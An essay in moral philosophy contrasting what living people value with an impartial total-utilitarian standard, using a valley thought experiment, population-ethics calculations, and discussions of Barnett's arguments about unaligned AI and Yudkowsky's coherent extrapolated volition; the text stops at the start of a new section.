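# Human Values and the Impartial Utilitarian Standard in Judging Large Changes to Humanity

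## Two ways to judge a change to humanity

People who ask whether a large change to humanity would be good may be asking either of two questions. One is whether the change would serve what living people care about, including their families, countries, languages and usually the survival of the human species. The other is whether the world would contain more welfare afterwards, counting everyone's welfare equally, human or not. Moral philosophers have long worked on both questions, mostly under other names. Lately the two have come up together in arguments about genetic engineering and artificial minds.

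The answers often agree. Eradicating smallpox gave people something they badly wanted and made lives better. But suppose two thousand people farm a mountain valley, speak their own language and hold festivals at graves that go back centuries. They want this way of life to continue more than they want anything else, but it ends. Their children move to the coast and do well enough there, the language dies with its last speakers, and over eighty years about twenty thousand newcomers settle the valley. Nobody dies by violence or forces the farmers out. The newcomers take no interest in the festivals, but they live longer than the farmers did and enjoy their days more.

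This is close to the worst thing that could have happened by the farmers' own values, but it is a large gain in total welfare, because twenty thousand good lives outweigh the real loss in the last speakers' grief. The same conflict could arise for humanity as a whole if its successors were very different people or not people at all. The two standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. If people want more cheap meat, and farms supply it by keeping billions more animals in misery, living people get what they want while total welfare may well fall.

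*Held values* are what living people actually care about, whether or not they should. The *utilitarian standard* is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, whoever has it.

### A fact about minds and a claim about value

Whether the change served the farmers' values is a question about the farmers' minds. An anthropologist could answer it by interviewing them, or by watching what they gave up to keep the festivals going, without judging whether the festivals were worth keeping. The utilitarian standard also requires facts, including how many newcomers there are and how their lives go. But it includes the claim that a world with more welfare is better, which no amount of interviewing could establish.

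Philosophers call a statement *descriptive* if it reports how things are, including what people think is good, and *normative* if it is about what really is good or what anyone ought to do. Barrett (2026) points out in *Morality*, an article for an encyclopedia of cognitive science, that the word "morality" covers both. Barrett imagines one community that believes eating meat is bad and another that believes it is good. Both reports of what the communities believe can be true at once, but a survey of those beliefs will not settle whether both communities can be right.

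The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives a test for telling the descriptive and normative senses of morality apart. An outsider can accept a full account of a group's moral code without drawing any conclusion about how she should behave, but accepting a normative account means regarding some conduct as wrong, perhaps including conduct that tempts her. So a stranger who reads the anthropologist's report on the valley can believe all of it and still think the change was for the best.

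The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals shift from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without remarking on the change. He asked them to give a reason for this step. In the valley, the step would be from "the farmers treasured the festivals" to "it is bad that the festivals ended", and the missing reason would be something like "it is bad when people lose what they treasure most". Many readers will accept that reason, but it is a normative claim, and it looks weaker if what the people treasure is a slave market. Anyone who judges by held values, rather than just reporting them, relies on some such premise, so she has no more right than the utilitarian to claim that the facts alone support her.

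In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill thought he could connect what people want directly with what is good. He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to all persons together. If this argument worked, the utilitarian standard, or something near it, would follow from facts about what people desire.

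G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought the mistake was obvious. "Visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that they ought to desire it, and people can have bad desires. Mill has a partial defence, because he began by saying that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and he spoke of evidence, which can be good without being conclusive. But if desire is only evidence, what people value can still differ from what is good. Mill's last step is weaker, because each farmer can want to be happy without wanting twenty thousand strangers to be happy, or having a reason to count their happiness equally with his own.

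It is no easier to infer what people want from what is good. Even proof that the newcomers' lives made the world better would not change what the farmers had wanted.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any normative truth for the utilitarian to be right about. One source of this doubt is Hume, who wrote that if you look at a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives and thoughts but never the vice itself, which "lies in yourself, not in the object". Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that there is no universal morality, only the actual moralities of societies or individuals. On a view like that, "more welfare is better" describes the utilitarian's own outlook. The two questions still stay separate, because a utilitarian may approve of a change that nearly all her neighbours hate. But relativism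 does threaten the authority of her verdict over theirs. The distinction also doesn't require an unbridgeable gap between facts and values. Someone who thinks that a good argument could one day take us from facts to values can use it too, as long as she agrees that the argument is needed.

### Welfare, and whose welfare counts

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. A cathedral has no welfare, however magnificent it is, because nothing can go well or badly for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes welfare as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good only as a means. Money is normally a means, while the pleasure or friendship it helps bring about may be part of welfare itself. Many writers say "well-being" or "utility" instead. The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism* treats all three words as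 typically meaning the same thing, but uses "happiness" for something narrower.

One of the main theories of welfare holds that a life goes well when a person gets what they want. If that theory is true, the farmers' values count toward welfare, since every thwarted wish for the festivals to go on is a loss of welfare. The two standards still differ, because a utilitarian adds up the farmers' and newcomers' wishes and the total can go against the farmers, while someone who judges by what the farmers valued does not add up wishes at all.

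A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog is a moral patient and a vase is not. The rule against smashing a neighbour's vase protects the neighbour. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* separates the question of which beings have welfare from the question of whose welfare people should care about. Both questions become urgent when the successors are not human. If twenty thousand machines had settled the valley, and they felt nothing and wanted nothing, they would have no welfare, and the utilitarian would have no benefit to weigh against the farmers' grief.

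Utilitarians use *impartiality* to mean that a given amount of welfare has the same value whoever enjoys it. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* links it to the equal consideration of interests. Under equal consideration, creatures can still matter to different degrees. If a snail can feel only faint pain, its pain adds little to the total because there is little of it.

*Speciesism* is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. A person who discounts the suffering of a being that suffers exactly as a human does, because it is not human, is a speciesist. Giving snails less weight on the ground that they feel less is not speciesism, since the reason is how much they feel and not their species. People mostly use the word as an accusation, but the definition leaves open whether speciesism is wrong. The utilitarian standard excludes it. Held values may well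 contain it, and an accurate description of what people value has to include any such loyalty to species.

### Where the wording comes from

The contrast between present human values and an impartial utilitarian ethic comes, in roughly these words, from an argument about artificial intelligence. Matthew Barnett published it as *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* on 8 April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Barnett (2024) asked how bad it would be if humans built AI systems that do not share human preferences. He answered that it depends on one's moral view, and he worked through three. Total utilitarians who look to the very long run want the cosmos to fill up with happy beings. "Human species preservationists" want above all for the human species to continue. A third group cares most about people who are alive now or soon will be.

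Barnett argued in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that, from a utilitarian perspective, it is unclear whether AIs without human preferences would be worse than AIs with them. A utilitarian cares whether the AIs are moral patients and whether their lives go well, and Barnett saw no strong reason to expect AIs with human preferences to do better by those criteria. He found the preservationist view unappealing, partly because it is speciesist.

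Barnett (2023) had made a related argument a few months earlier in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, where he objected to treating alignment as the same goal as making sure that AI development goes ethically. The phrase "human values" adds to the confusion because it can mean either what humans happen to value or what is worth valuing.

In the comments under the 2024 post, Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, argued that future humans would probably share more of his values than unaligned AIs would. Barnett replied that Shah might be overlooking the difference between "the values currently held by existing humans" and "a more cosmopolitan, utilitarian ethical value system". He granted that someone who wants to preserve the present generation's values has reason to keep changes to the world small. But he thought many changes could transform those values without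 being bad by utilitarian standards. For example, humans might start to engineer their own genes or upload themselves onto computers, or a conscious alien species of human-level ability might come through a portal and settle on Earth. He said it was far from obvious that an impartial utilitarian should expect these changes to make things worse, though he did not say that any of them would be an improvement.

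Barnett's phrase combines cosmopolitanism with adding up welfare, but someone can accept the first without the second. A believer in universal rights can be cosmopolitan, caring about beings wherever and whatever they are, and still refuse to add up welfare. The utilitarian standard gives definite verdicts because it does add up welfare. The two things Barnett contrasted, the values of living people and the utilitarian standard, also partly overlap, since some living people are utilitarians. How many there are is relevant to what living people want, but not to whether the utilitarians are right.

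### Two mistakes

One mistake is to call a change bad because its results would be unlike us. The newcomers in the valley do not keep the festivals, but nobody can tell from that alone whether their lives go well. Unlikeness might be evidence of lower welfare, for instance if minds built very differently from human ones turned out to feel less, but somebody would have to argue for that. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts, Barnett called the wish to privilege human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". The final qualification matters because a person who judges by held values has not agreed to take up an impartial perspective. She can prefer a human future without claiming that it would contain more welfare.

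Utilitarians are prone to the opposite mistake of calling a change good because total welfare rises, then talking as if that settled what people want. Suppose an official with reliable forecasts of the newcomers' welfare tells the farmers in the valley that they ought to be pleased. Even if his forecasts and the utilitarian standard are both correct, he has not shown that the farmers want the change, that they have consented to it, or that they would be confused to resist it. At most, he can honestly tell them that the change is good and that it will destroy what they care about most.

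## What counts as the values people hold

The official in the valley can tell the farmers that they are about to lose what they care about most only if he knows what that is. The story stipulates what they care about. In real life this is harder to know, because people say one thing and do another, and some would give a third answer if they had a month to think.

Holding a value means caring about something, which takes more than a passing wish. Someone who cares about a festival will usually make some sacrifices to keep it going, and she minds when it goes badly. She also takes it into account when she plans her year. Few people show all these tendencies all the time, so whether someone holds a value is partly a matter of degree. It can also change over time, as people come to care about things and stop. A complete description of a held value therefore includes the person, the time and the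 thing she cares about.

### One shopper and three verdicts

Ruth tells a pollster that animals matter and that nobody should keep pigs in crates. That evening she buys the cheapest bacon in the shop, which she half knows comes from pigs in crates. If she spent a month reading and thinking about pigs, she might decide that killing them for food is wrong however kindly farmers treat them.

Suppose parliament closes the crate farms and subsidises farms where pigs live outdoors, and the price of bacon triples. The law is a gain judged by what Ruth says, but a loss judged by what she buys, because it takes away the product she kept choosing. After her month of reading, she might judge it a small improvement that spends public money on something wrong.

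Economists would call Ruth's choice of bacon a *revealed preference*. One might take such preferences to be her real values and discount what she says, since people can state values they don't hold. Michael Smith, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), discusses an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A rule of etiquette says that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Many people know this rule and can state it correctly but have no desire to follow it. Ruth's "animals matter" could likewise be a rule she recognises but has never embraced.

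But the bacon is weak evidence too. One shopper's choice affects hardly any pigs, so Ruth can buy cheap bacon and still sincerely prefer a law that makes everyone stop, herself included. If she votes for that law, her vote is also a choice, and it reveals the opposite of what her shopping did. People also fail to act on what they care about. Smith quotes Michael Stocker's list of things, including tiredness, illness and despair, that can sap the will without changing a person's view of what is good. Smith concludes that someone who judges an option desirable either has some motive to pursue it or is being irrational. That motive may be weaker than hunger at the end of a working day.

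What Ruth says and what she buys are therefore both evidence about her present concern for pigs. More evidence would help, such as whether she would pay extra if the label were accurate. The month of reading, however, concerns what she *would* care about, which may be something she doesn't care about at all today.

### Idealised values

Idealised values are what people would care about if they were better informed and had reflected longer. Some philosophers think these values determine what is valuable, and don't merely forecast Ruth's opinions. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of David Lewis's part of the same symposium, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis points out that this is only a schema until someone specifies what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we"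 are, and whether the definition is necessarily true or just happens to be true.

A theory of this sort is *dispositional*, because it explains value by how people are disposed to respond, just as we might explain "poisonous" by what a substance would do to someone who swallowed it. The closely related ideal-adviser theory explains value by what a fully informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth. Framing this as advice is useful because the two have different needs. A Ruth who knew all of medicine would not need a first-aid course, but she might well want the actual Ruth to take one.

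These theories are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about their own values without requiring values to exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Smith thinks a dispositional theory also solves a puzzle about motivation. Moral judgements look like beliefs and seem to motivate people, but motivation requires desire, and a belief is not a desire. If believing an action right is believing that you would favour it under suitable conditions, and favouring is a kind of desiring, then it is less mysterious that the belief tends to motivate people.

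Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, wanted such a theory to work out what goal to give a machine much more capable than people. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

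*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this to everyone. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together, as far as their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because he doesn't want to model what each person would decide alone. The clause about who people wish they were matters most. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred wants it now.

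Yudkowsky also describes how such an extrapolation can go badly. It has *spread* when the result is unpredictable, and *muddle* when the person would be unhappy whichever way things went. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Ruth would accept at once that her bacon came from a crate farm, so a volition that relies only on that fact has a short distance. Her possible conclusion about killing is more distant, and it has a lot of spread because she may never reach it.

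Yudkowsky warns that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should leave it there, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's values and too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. This applies to the official in the valley if he tells the farmers that they would welcome the newcomers on reflection, because he cannot check that claim and it happens to suit him.

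### Reflection may not have one end point

Suppose Ruth reads reports from inside slaughterhouses and then spends a week on a hill farm where the pigs seem content. She might become a vegetarian and think the farm was a pleasant exception. If she visits the farm first, she might come to believe in good farming and read the reports as a list of abuses to stamp out. She learns the same facts either way, so if the order can make this much difference, there is no single view she would reach by learning them.

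A defender can reply that neither Ruth has finished. Each should find out how the order swayed her and correct for it, and perhaps the two would then agree. But I know of no argument that they must, and the same problem arises when each decides how to make the correction. More facts about pigs won't settle whether she should trust what she felt in the slaughterhouse or what she thinks in a calm hour afterwards, or how much she should give up for the sake of consistency.

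Letting Ruth choose her own method of reflection may not work, because she might now prefer a method in which she never hears about the crates. Asking which method an idealised Ruth would choose is circular, because we need a method before we can say who the idealised Ruth is. Her approval of the method afterwards does little to justify it, because converts to a cult also approve of how they were converted.

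Different people may also end up valuing different things. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories, which hold that to be a value is to be disposed to draw a certain response from us, because it is unclear what to say when people respond differently. Smith allows for a bleak answer, that the theory correctly describes what people mean by "right" but nothing in the world fits the description.

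A more modest answer relies on reflection only where it converges. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article on Yudkowsky's proposal, contrasts pizza toppings, about which people may always disagree, with being turned into paperclips by a machine, which nearly everyone would reject under any sensible extrapolation of their values. A machine following the proposal would prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not interfere with their pizza toppings. Yudkowsky adds that predictions about what we would want after distant reflection should carry more weight in forbidding actions than in requiring them. An 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes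 we have.

I think the objection seriously weakens the idea that each person already has one complete set of idealised values that someone could work out. It matters much less for simple cases like the diamond. Most large changes to humanity are not simple cases, so anyone who claims that people would approve of one "on reflection" needs to say which process of reflection they mean. Whether that process would tend to lead people towards utilitarianism is a further question.

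### Values with "my" in them

Ruth wants her children to flourish. She also wants children in general to flourish, though she does less to help them. If a successor adopted Ruth's values word for word, it would also want children in general to flourish, but by "my children should flourish" it would mean its own children, not Ruth's. If the two families needed the same house, Ruth and the successor would each want it for their own family.

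We could instead raise the successor to want Ruth's children, by name, to flourish. Her children would gain an ally, but the successor would not share Ruth's value, because Ruth cares about them as *hers* and would have cared just as much about different children if she had had those. A *holder-relative* value (philosophers usually say "agent-relative") refers to the person who holds it. When someone else takes on such a value, it can keep either its form, so that the new holder cares about her own children, or its object, so that she cares about Ruth's, but not both. The value "children should flourish" does not refer to its holder, so anyone can take it on unchanged.

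Many of the values people most want to hand on are holder-relative, such as loyalty to our language, our country or our species. The newcomers in the valley might revere their ancestors' graves exactly as the farmers do, and therefore tend graves somewhere else. Aliens who perfectly copied human loyalty to one's own kind would be loyal to aliens. So a person who hopes that our successors will "share our values" should say which values she means, because for some of them perfect copying would not give her what she wants.

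### Frustration and loss

The last speakers of a language die wanting it to live on. Their value is *frustrated*, because they hold it until they die but the language dies out. Their grandchildren don't miss the language. The value is *lost* in them, because they don't hold it.

A value and the thing people value can each survive without the other. Festivals might continue for tourists long after the last person stopped caring about them, and exiles can go on caring for generations about a place they will never return to.

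Sometimes the loss of a value itself frustrates a wish. If the grandparents wanted the festivals to continue and also wanted their grandchildren to love them, then the grandchildren's indifference frustrates the second wish even if somebody else keeps the festivals going. But people don't want all their values to last. A woman who loves tennis at twenty may not care whether she still loves it at eighty. To judge how bad a change is by people's own values, an observer therefore has to ask which of the lost values people wanted to last, rather than just count the losses.

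He should also keep counting the old people's wishes after they die. If one of them had a wish about the valley a century from now, what happens there can still go against it. Whether this makes her life go worse depends on what welfare is.

### Before or after

The end of the valley's way of life was a disaster by the grandparents' values, but not by the values of the people who live there eighty years later. If a change alters what people value, which values should we use to judge it?

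The values people hold after a change are a flawed test of it, because a drug that made everyone delighted to have taken it would pass, whatever else it did. But the values they hold beforehand can be too rigid. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which ancient Greeks get to fix the values of the future and would have chosen glorious death in battle. They would have been horrified to see a future with few such deaths, and most people alive now are glad that the Greeks had no veto.

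Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), looks at the same difficulty within a single life. A man knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single, so he will regret either choice. In the reverse case, he would be content with either. He can still ask which regret would be milder or which contentment deeper, but knowing only that he would later approve of his choice does not help him choose. Bykvist also argues that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to whether you should lead it. The grandchildren would have hated the coast if they had grown up in the valley, but on Bykvist's view that is no reason to think they were mistaken to live on the coast.

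L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that people often can't know beforehand what it will be like to hold their later values. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say it is wonderful and that no human could understand why, but they are now judging as vampires. Paul thinks having a first child is similar in important ways. Since you can't compare the two lives by imagining them, she suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

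That is good advice for Ruth, who will be there to make the discovery. It is much less useful to the farmers, because they won't become the newcomers. In a replacement, where other beings come to live in place of humans, nobody who held the earlier values comes to hold the later ones, so judging by the later values means taking someone else's side.

Dispositional theories face the timing problem too. If value depends on what we are disposed to value, a change that made everyone enjoy cruelty would seem to make cruelty good. Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". One response is to tie the definition to the dispositions people have now. The change would then alter what people valued, but cruelty would still be bad by our present standards. Arbital does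 something like this when it ties what a speaker means by "right" to her own extrapolated volition at the time she speaks. But the Greeks could have tied the definition to their own dispositions in the same way, and theirs were different from ours.

The best compromise is probably to ask whether the people before the change would, on reflection, have accepted how their values were going to change. This test separates changes caused by argument and new knowledge from changes caused by a drug. Reflection might even have persuaded the Greeks to stop valuing death in battle. But the test depends on idealised values, so it is open to all the same doubts about where reflection ends. The values people actually hold are held at a particular time, and when someone says that a large change would be bad by the values people hold, the natural reading is that they mean the values held before the change.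 Barnett meant this when he spoke of the values of existing humans.

### Whose values

Even with the date fixed, people disagree. Suppose Ruth and her neighbours Tom and Agnes are comparing three policies on pigs. Ruth ranks outdoor farms first, a ban on pig farming second and crates last. Tom wants the ban, and prefers crates to outdoor farms because he thinks outdoor farms make killing look respectable. Agnes wants cheap bacon, so she ranks crates first, outdoor farms second and the ban last. Two of the three prefer outdoor farms to a ban, two prefer a ban to crates, and two prefer crates to outdoor farms. These majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no answer to what the three of them want until somebody picks a rule for combining their rankings.

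The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every voting rule based only on people's rankings must violate at least one of a short list of conditions that seem hard to give up. One of these conditions is that no single person dictates the result.

One option is to count how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. This needs a common scale for strength of feeling, which nobody has, and it can reward people for wanting terrible things. Arbital considers a scheme that settles the outcome by bargaining among everyone's idealised wishes, and lets a person chosen by lottery decide everything if the bargaining fails. A note added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone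 else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% agree on what heaven is, the expected value to them of failed bargaining is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% the whole future in return for a promise of no hell.

Arbital proposes counting every living human equally and leaving out the dead. Its reasons are mostly about avoiding conflict, since living people can object to being left out and "everyone now living" is an easy line to agree on. A commenter on the article doubts that agreement would be so easy. Others might give weight to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, or to people in proportion to their present influence, and those with the most influence now would lose a great deal under equal shares. The article also raises the concern that 90% of humanity might, after any reasonable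 reflection, favour a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. Its remedy is to let the people who built the system veto the result and then exclude whatever in people's wishes would ignore the welfare of others. That may be wise, but it is also a moral judgement about which values should count.

Animals get no share of influence of their own in this scheme. Arbital replies that people who object can spend part of their own influence on protecting animals, and that a small minority who felt strongly would probably succeed, since few others would strongly want to hurt animals. How much pigs count would then depend on how much Ruth and people like her care about them, whereas on the utilitarian standard a pig's misery counts even if nobody cares about it.

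## What the utilitarian standard counts

A utilitarian enters the pig's misery and Ruth's enjoyment of her bacon in the same sum. Let *w* stand for how well a being's whole life goes for that being, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad to live. The value of an outcome is then

V = Σ wᵢ

where *i* runs over every moral patient who lives in that outcome. One outcome is better than another if its V is higher.

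This short formula contains four claims, and people can reject any one of them while keeping the rest.

Only welfare goes into the sum. *Types of Utilitarianism* calls this claim welfarism. When a language dies, the grief of its last speakers lowers the sum, but the language has no welfare of its own to count. Egalitarians reject welfarism if they think inequality is bad even when it benefits some people and harms nobody.

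The formula also adds up benefits across people, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. It follows that preventing enough mild headaches is better than saving a life, which many people find hard to accept. The textbook replies that most people already accept trades of this kind, since hardly anyone wants extremely low speed limits even though they would save lives.

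Nothing multiplies *w*. A being's welfare gets no extra weight because the being is human, lives nearby or is alive today.

Finally, the list of beings can change. Bringing a happy being into existence adds a positive term to V, just as making an existing being happier raises a term already there. Philosophers call this the *total view*.

The formula ranks outcomes. Drawing conclusions from it about what anyone should do also requires consequentialism, the view that one ought always to promote overall value. Someone who rejects consequentialism can agree that the end of the valley's way of life raised V and still think it would have been wrong to bring it about by cheating the farmers. Welfare also counts in full whatever the motives behind it, even when it is a by-product of activity aimed at something else.

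### Sidgwick and Singer

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known argument for adding up welfare in this way in *The Methods of Ethics*. He began with how a sensible person thinks about her own life. She doesn't prefer a small good now to a larger one later just because it comes sooner, so she forms an idea of her good on the whole by combining the goods of all the moments of her life, without favoring any moment for when it comes. Sidgwick thought we form the idea of universal good in the same way, by combining the goods of all individuals. He found it self-evident that no individual's good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", though philosophers dispute whether there is any such point of view.

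The step from one life to many is open to doubt. A woman who has a tooth pulled today is the same woman who enjoys her dinner next month, so she gets something back for the pain. The farmers in the valley get nothing back from the newcomers' enjoyment. Sidgwick would reply that this concerns who receives the good and doesn't change how much good there is. A critic can accept that reply and still think it matters who receives the good.

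Sidgwick counted the happiness of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, because leaving any out seemed to him "arbitrary and unreasonable". He admitted that it is unclear how to compare a person's pleasures with an animal's, but anyone who thinks animals matter at all has the same difficulty, utilitarian or not. He also thought that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, although our effects on later people are harder to predict.

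Sidgwick then asked how large a population should be if a larger one would be less happy on average, a question he thought many earlier utilitarians had overlooked. He answered that the population should grow until V, the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, is as large as possible. He knew that such precision looks absurd beside the rough guesses people have to make in practice, but he thought people guess better when they know exactly what they are trying to estimate.

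The formula does not measure how welfare is distributed. Ten beings with a welfare of 50 each have the same total as five at 90 and five at 10. Sidgwick proposed choosing the more equal distribution when the totals are equal or nobody can tell which is larger, and he cited Jeremy Bentham's rule that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one.

In the twentieth century, Peter Singer's *All Animals are Equal* applied the idea of equality to animals. Singer defends equal consideration, which doesn't require treating everyone alike. A right to vote would be meaningless for a pig, just as a right to abortion would be meaningless for a man. But he argues that a pig's suffering should get the same weight as similar suffering in anyone else. An Oxford University Press summary of his position adds that a being must be able to suffer to have any interests.

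Equal consideration is a weaker claim than the utilitarian standard. It requires us to give similar interests similar weight, but it doesn't determine whether creating another being with interests makes things better.

### Ten humans and twenty newcomers

Suppose ten humans could live alone at a welfare of 60 each. In a second possible future, twenty newcomers who would not otherwise have existed live at 50 each, but the ten humans are crowded and live at 40 each.

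The total rises from 600 to 1,400. The average falls from 60 to about 46.7, because the newcomers and the humans are both below the old level. The change is therefore a large improvement if judged by the total, but a loss if judged by the average. *Population Ethics*, another chapter of the same online textbook, describes both views and several others.

On a *critical-level view*, a new life improves an outcome only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some level above zero. If N is the number of beings, Q their average welfare and α the critical level, the value of an outcome is N × (Q − α). Setting α to zero gives the total view. The value is 600 − 10α without the newcomers and 1,400 − 30α with them, so the change is an improvement only if α is below 40. The humans also end up at 40, but that is a coincidence. They lose 200 in total, or 10 per newcomer, so each newcomer's welfare must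 exceed the critical level by more than 10 to make up for the loss.

Other people would count only the ten humans who exist whatever happens. Each of them loses 20 and no one else's gains count, so on this view the change is worse.

| View | Value measured | Without newcomers | With newcomers | The change is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 600 | 1,400 | better |
| Average | Q | 60 | 46.7 | worse |
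| Critical level of 20 | N × (Q − 20) | 400 | 800 | better |
| Critical level of 45 | N × (Q − 45) | 150 | 50 | worse |
| Existing people only | welfare of the ten | 600 | 400 | worse |

The numbers in these calculations would be the same whether the newcomers were humans, intelligent octopuses or machines with feelings. A person can therefore give no extra weight to humans and still think the change is bad. Someone who calls a change good "from an impartial perspective" has left out a premise about population, and in this example that premise determines whether the change counts as good.

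Counting only existing people is not impartial if it means that newcomers' happiness matters less than other people's. But defenders of this view can argue instead that creating a being does it no favour, and that once newcomers exist, their welfare matters as much as anyone's.

Where newcomers come from also matters. Suppose the twenty already lived somewhere else, at 20 each, and moved. The same thirty beings exist with or without the move, but the move raises the total from 1,000 to 1,400 and the average from about 33.3 to 46.7, so all the views in the table favour it. Likewise, the valley's newcomers add to total welfare only to the extent that their lives there are better than the lives they would otherwise have had, or that they would not otherwise have lived.

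Barnett's argument about AI also depends on the choice of view. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concluded that the value of technical alignment work is very uncertain on the total view, and plausibly close to neutral. He thought the work was much more clearly beneficial on views that give priority to people alive now.

### The trouble with each view

On the total view, however good the lives in a world are, a world with enough lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this unwelcome consequence the *repugnant conclusion*. For example, if a life at 1 is barely worth living, a world of seven hundred such lives has a total of 700 and is better than a world of ten humans at 60, which has a total of 600.

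Defenders of the total view say that people are bad at imagining very large numbers and tend to picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is slightly good. They can also point out that the conclusion is hard to avoid. If ten others at 30 are added to the ten humans at 60, without affecting the first ten, nobody is worse off, so it is hard to see how the outcome could be worse. If everyone's welfare then changes to 50, the total rises from 900 to 1,000, the average rises from 45 to 50, and the inequality disappears, so this seems better. Twenty beings at 50 are therefore better than ten at 60. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Neither step assumes the total view. Parfit called this the *mere addition paradox*.

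The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has worse problems. Adding one tormented being at −30 to the ten humans at 60 lowers the average to about 51.8, while adding twenty beings with good lives at 45 lowers it to 50. So the average view favours creating the tormented being over the twenty with good lives. It also ranks one extremely happy person above ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy.

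Critical-level views lead to a similar result. With a critical level of 40, a life at −10 subtracts 50 from the value of an outcome, while twenty lives at 35 subtract 100 in total, although all twenty are worth living. Economists have nonetheless taken these views seriously. In *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2008) point out that technology now lets us affect which humans and other animals will live, and how many, so we need some answer.

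A *variable value* view is a compromise between the total and average views. Each extra being adds less than the one before, and the value of an outcome is Q × f(N), where f rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. On this view, the change with the twenty newcomers is an improvement if f(30) is more than about 29% larger than f(10). But in a large population the view behaves much like the average view, so it risks facing the same objections.

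Counting only existing people rests on a more general idea, the *person-affecting view* that an outcome can't be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up its appeal by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many people who hold such a view also think that existence can't be better or worse for someone than never having existed. Taken strictly, the two ideas imply that creating a miserable being doesn't make things worse either. If the twenty newcomers would live at −50, a strict person-affecting view would still count only the humans' loss of 200. Most people therefore want misery to count against creating a life without happiness counting in favour of it, but it is difficult to explain why the two should differ.

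In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) examines how hard it is to fit the idea that creating people is neutral into any coherent theory. One difficulty arises if we suppose that creating a person at a wellbeing level of 30 is exactly as good as not creating her, and that creating her at 50 is also exactly as good as not creating her. Then creating her at 30 is exactly as good as creating her at 50, even though she would be better off at 50.

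One way out is to deny that "neutral" means "exactly as good". In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study theories with a whole interval of welfare levels at which adding a life makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Suppose that interval runs from 30 to 45, and that a change is an improvement only if it is a gain at every level in the interval. The arrival of the twenty newcomers is a gain at 30 and a loss at 45, so the two futures can't be ranked. This is consistent and matches the unease many people feel about such comparisons, but someone who has to choose between the two futures gets no answer.

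The total view is simple and always gives a ranking, and its worst consequence follows from plausible premises even without it. This makes the case for the view reasonable but not decisive. Several impossibility theorems show that no theory of population can satisfy every principle people find attractive, so anyone who adopts one has to give up at least one of those principles.

### Ten humans and a hundred farmed animals

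The newcomers example changes the rule for counting while still counting everyone. The effect of non-speciesism is easier to see if we keep the rule fixed and change who is counted.

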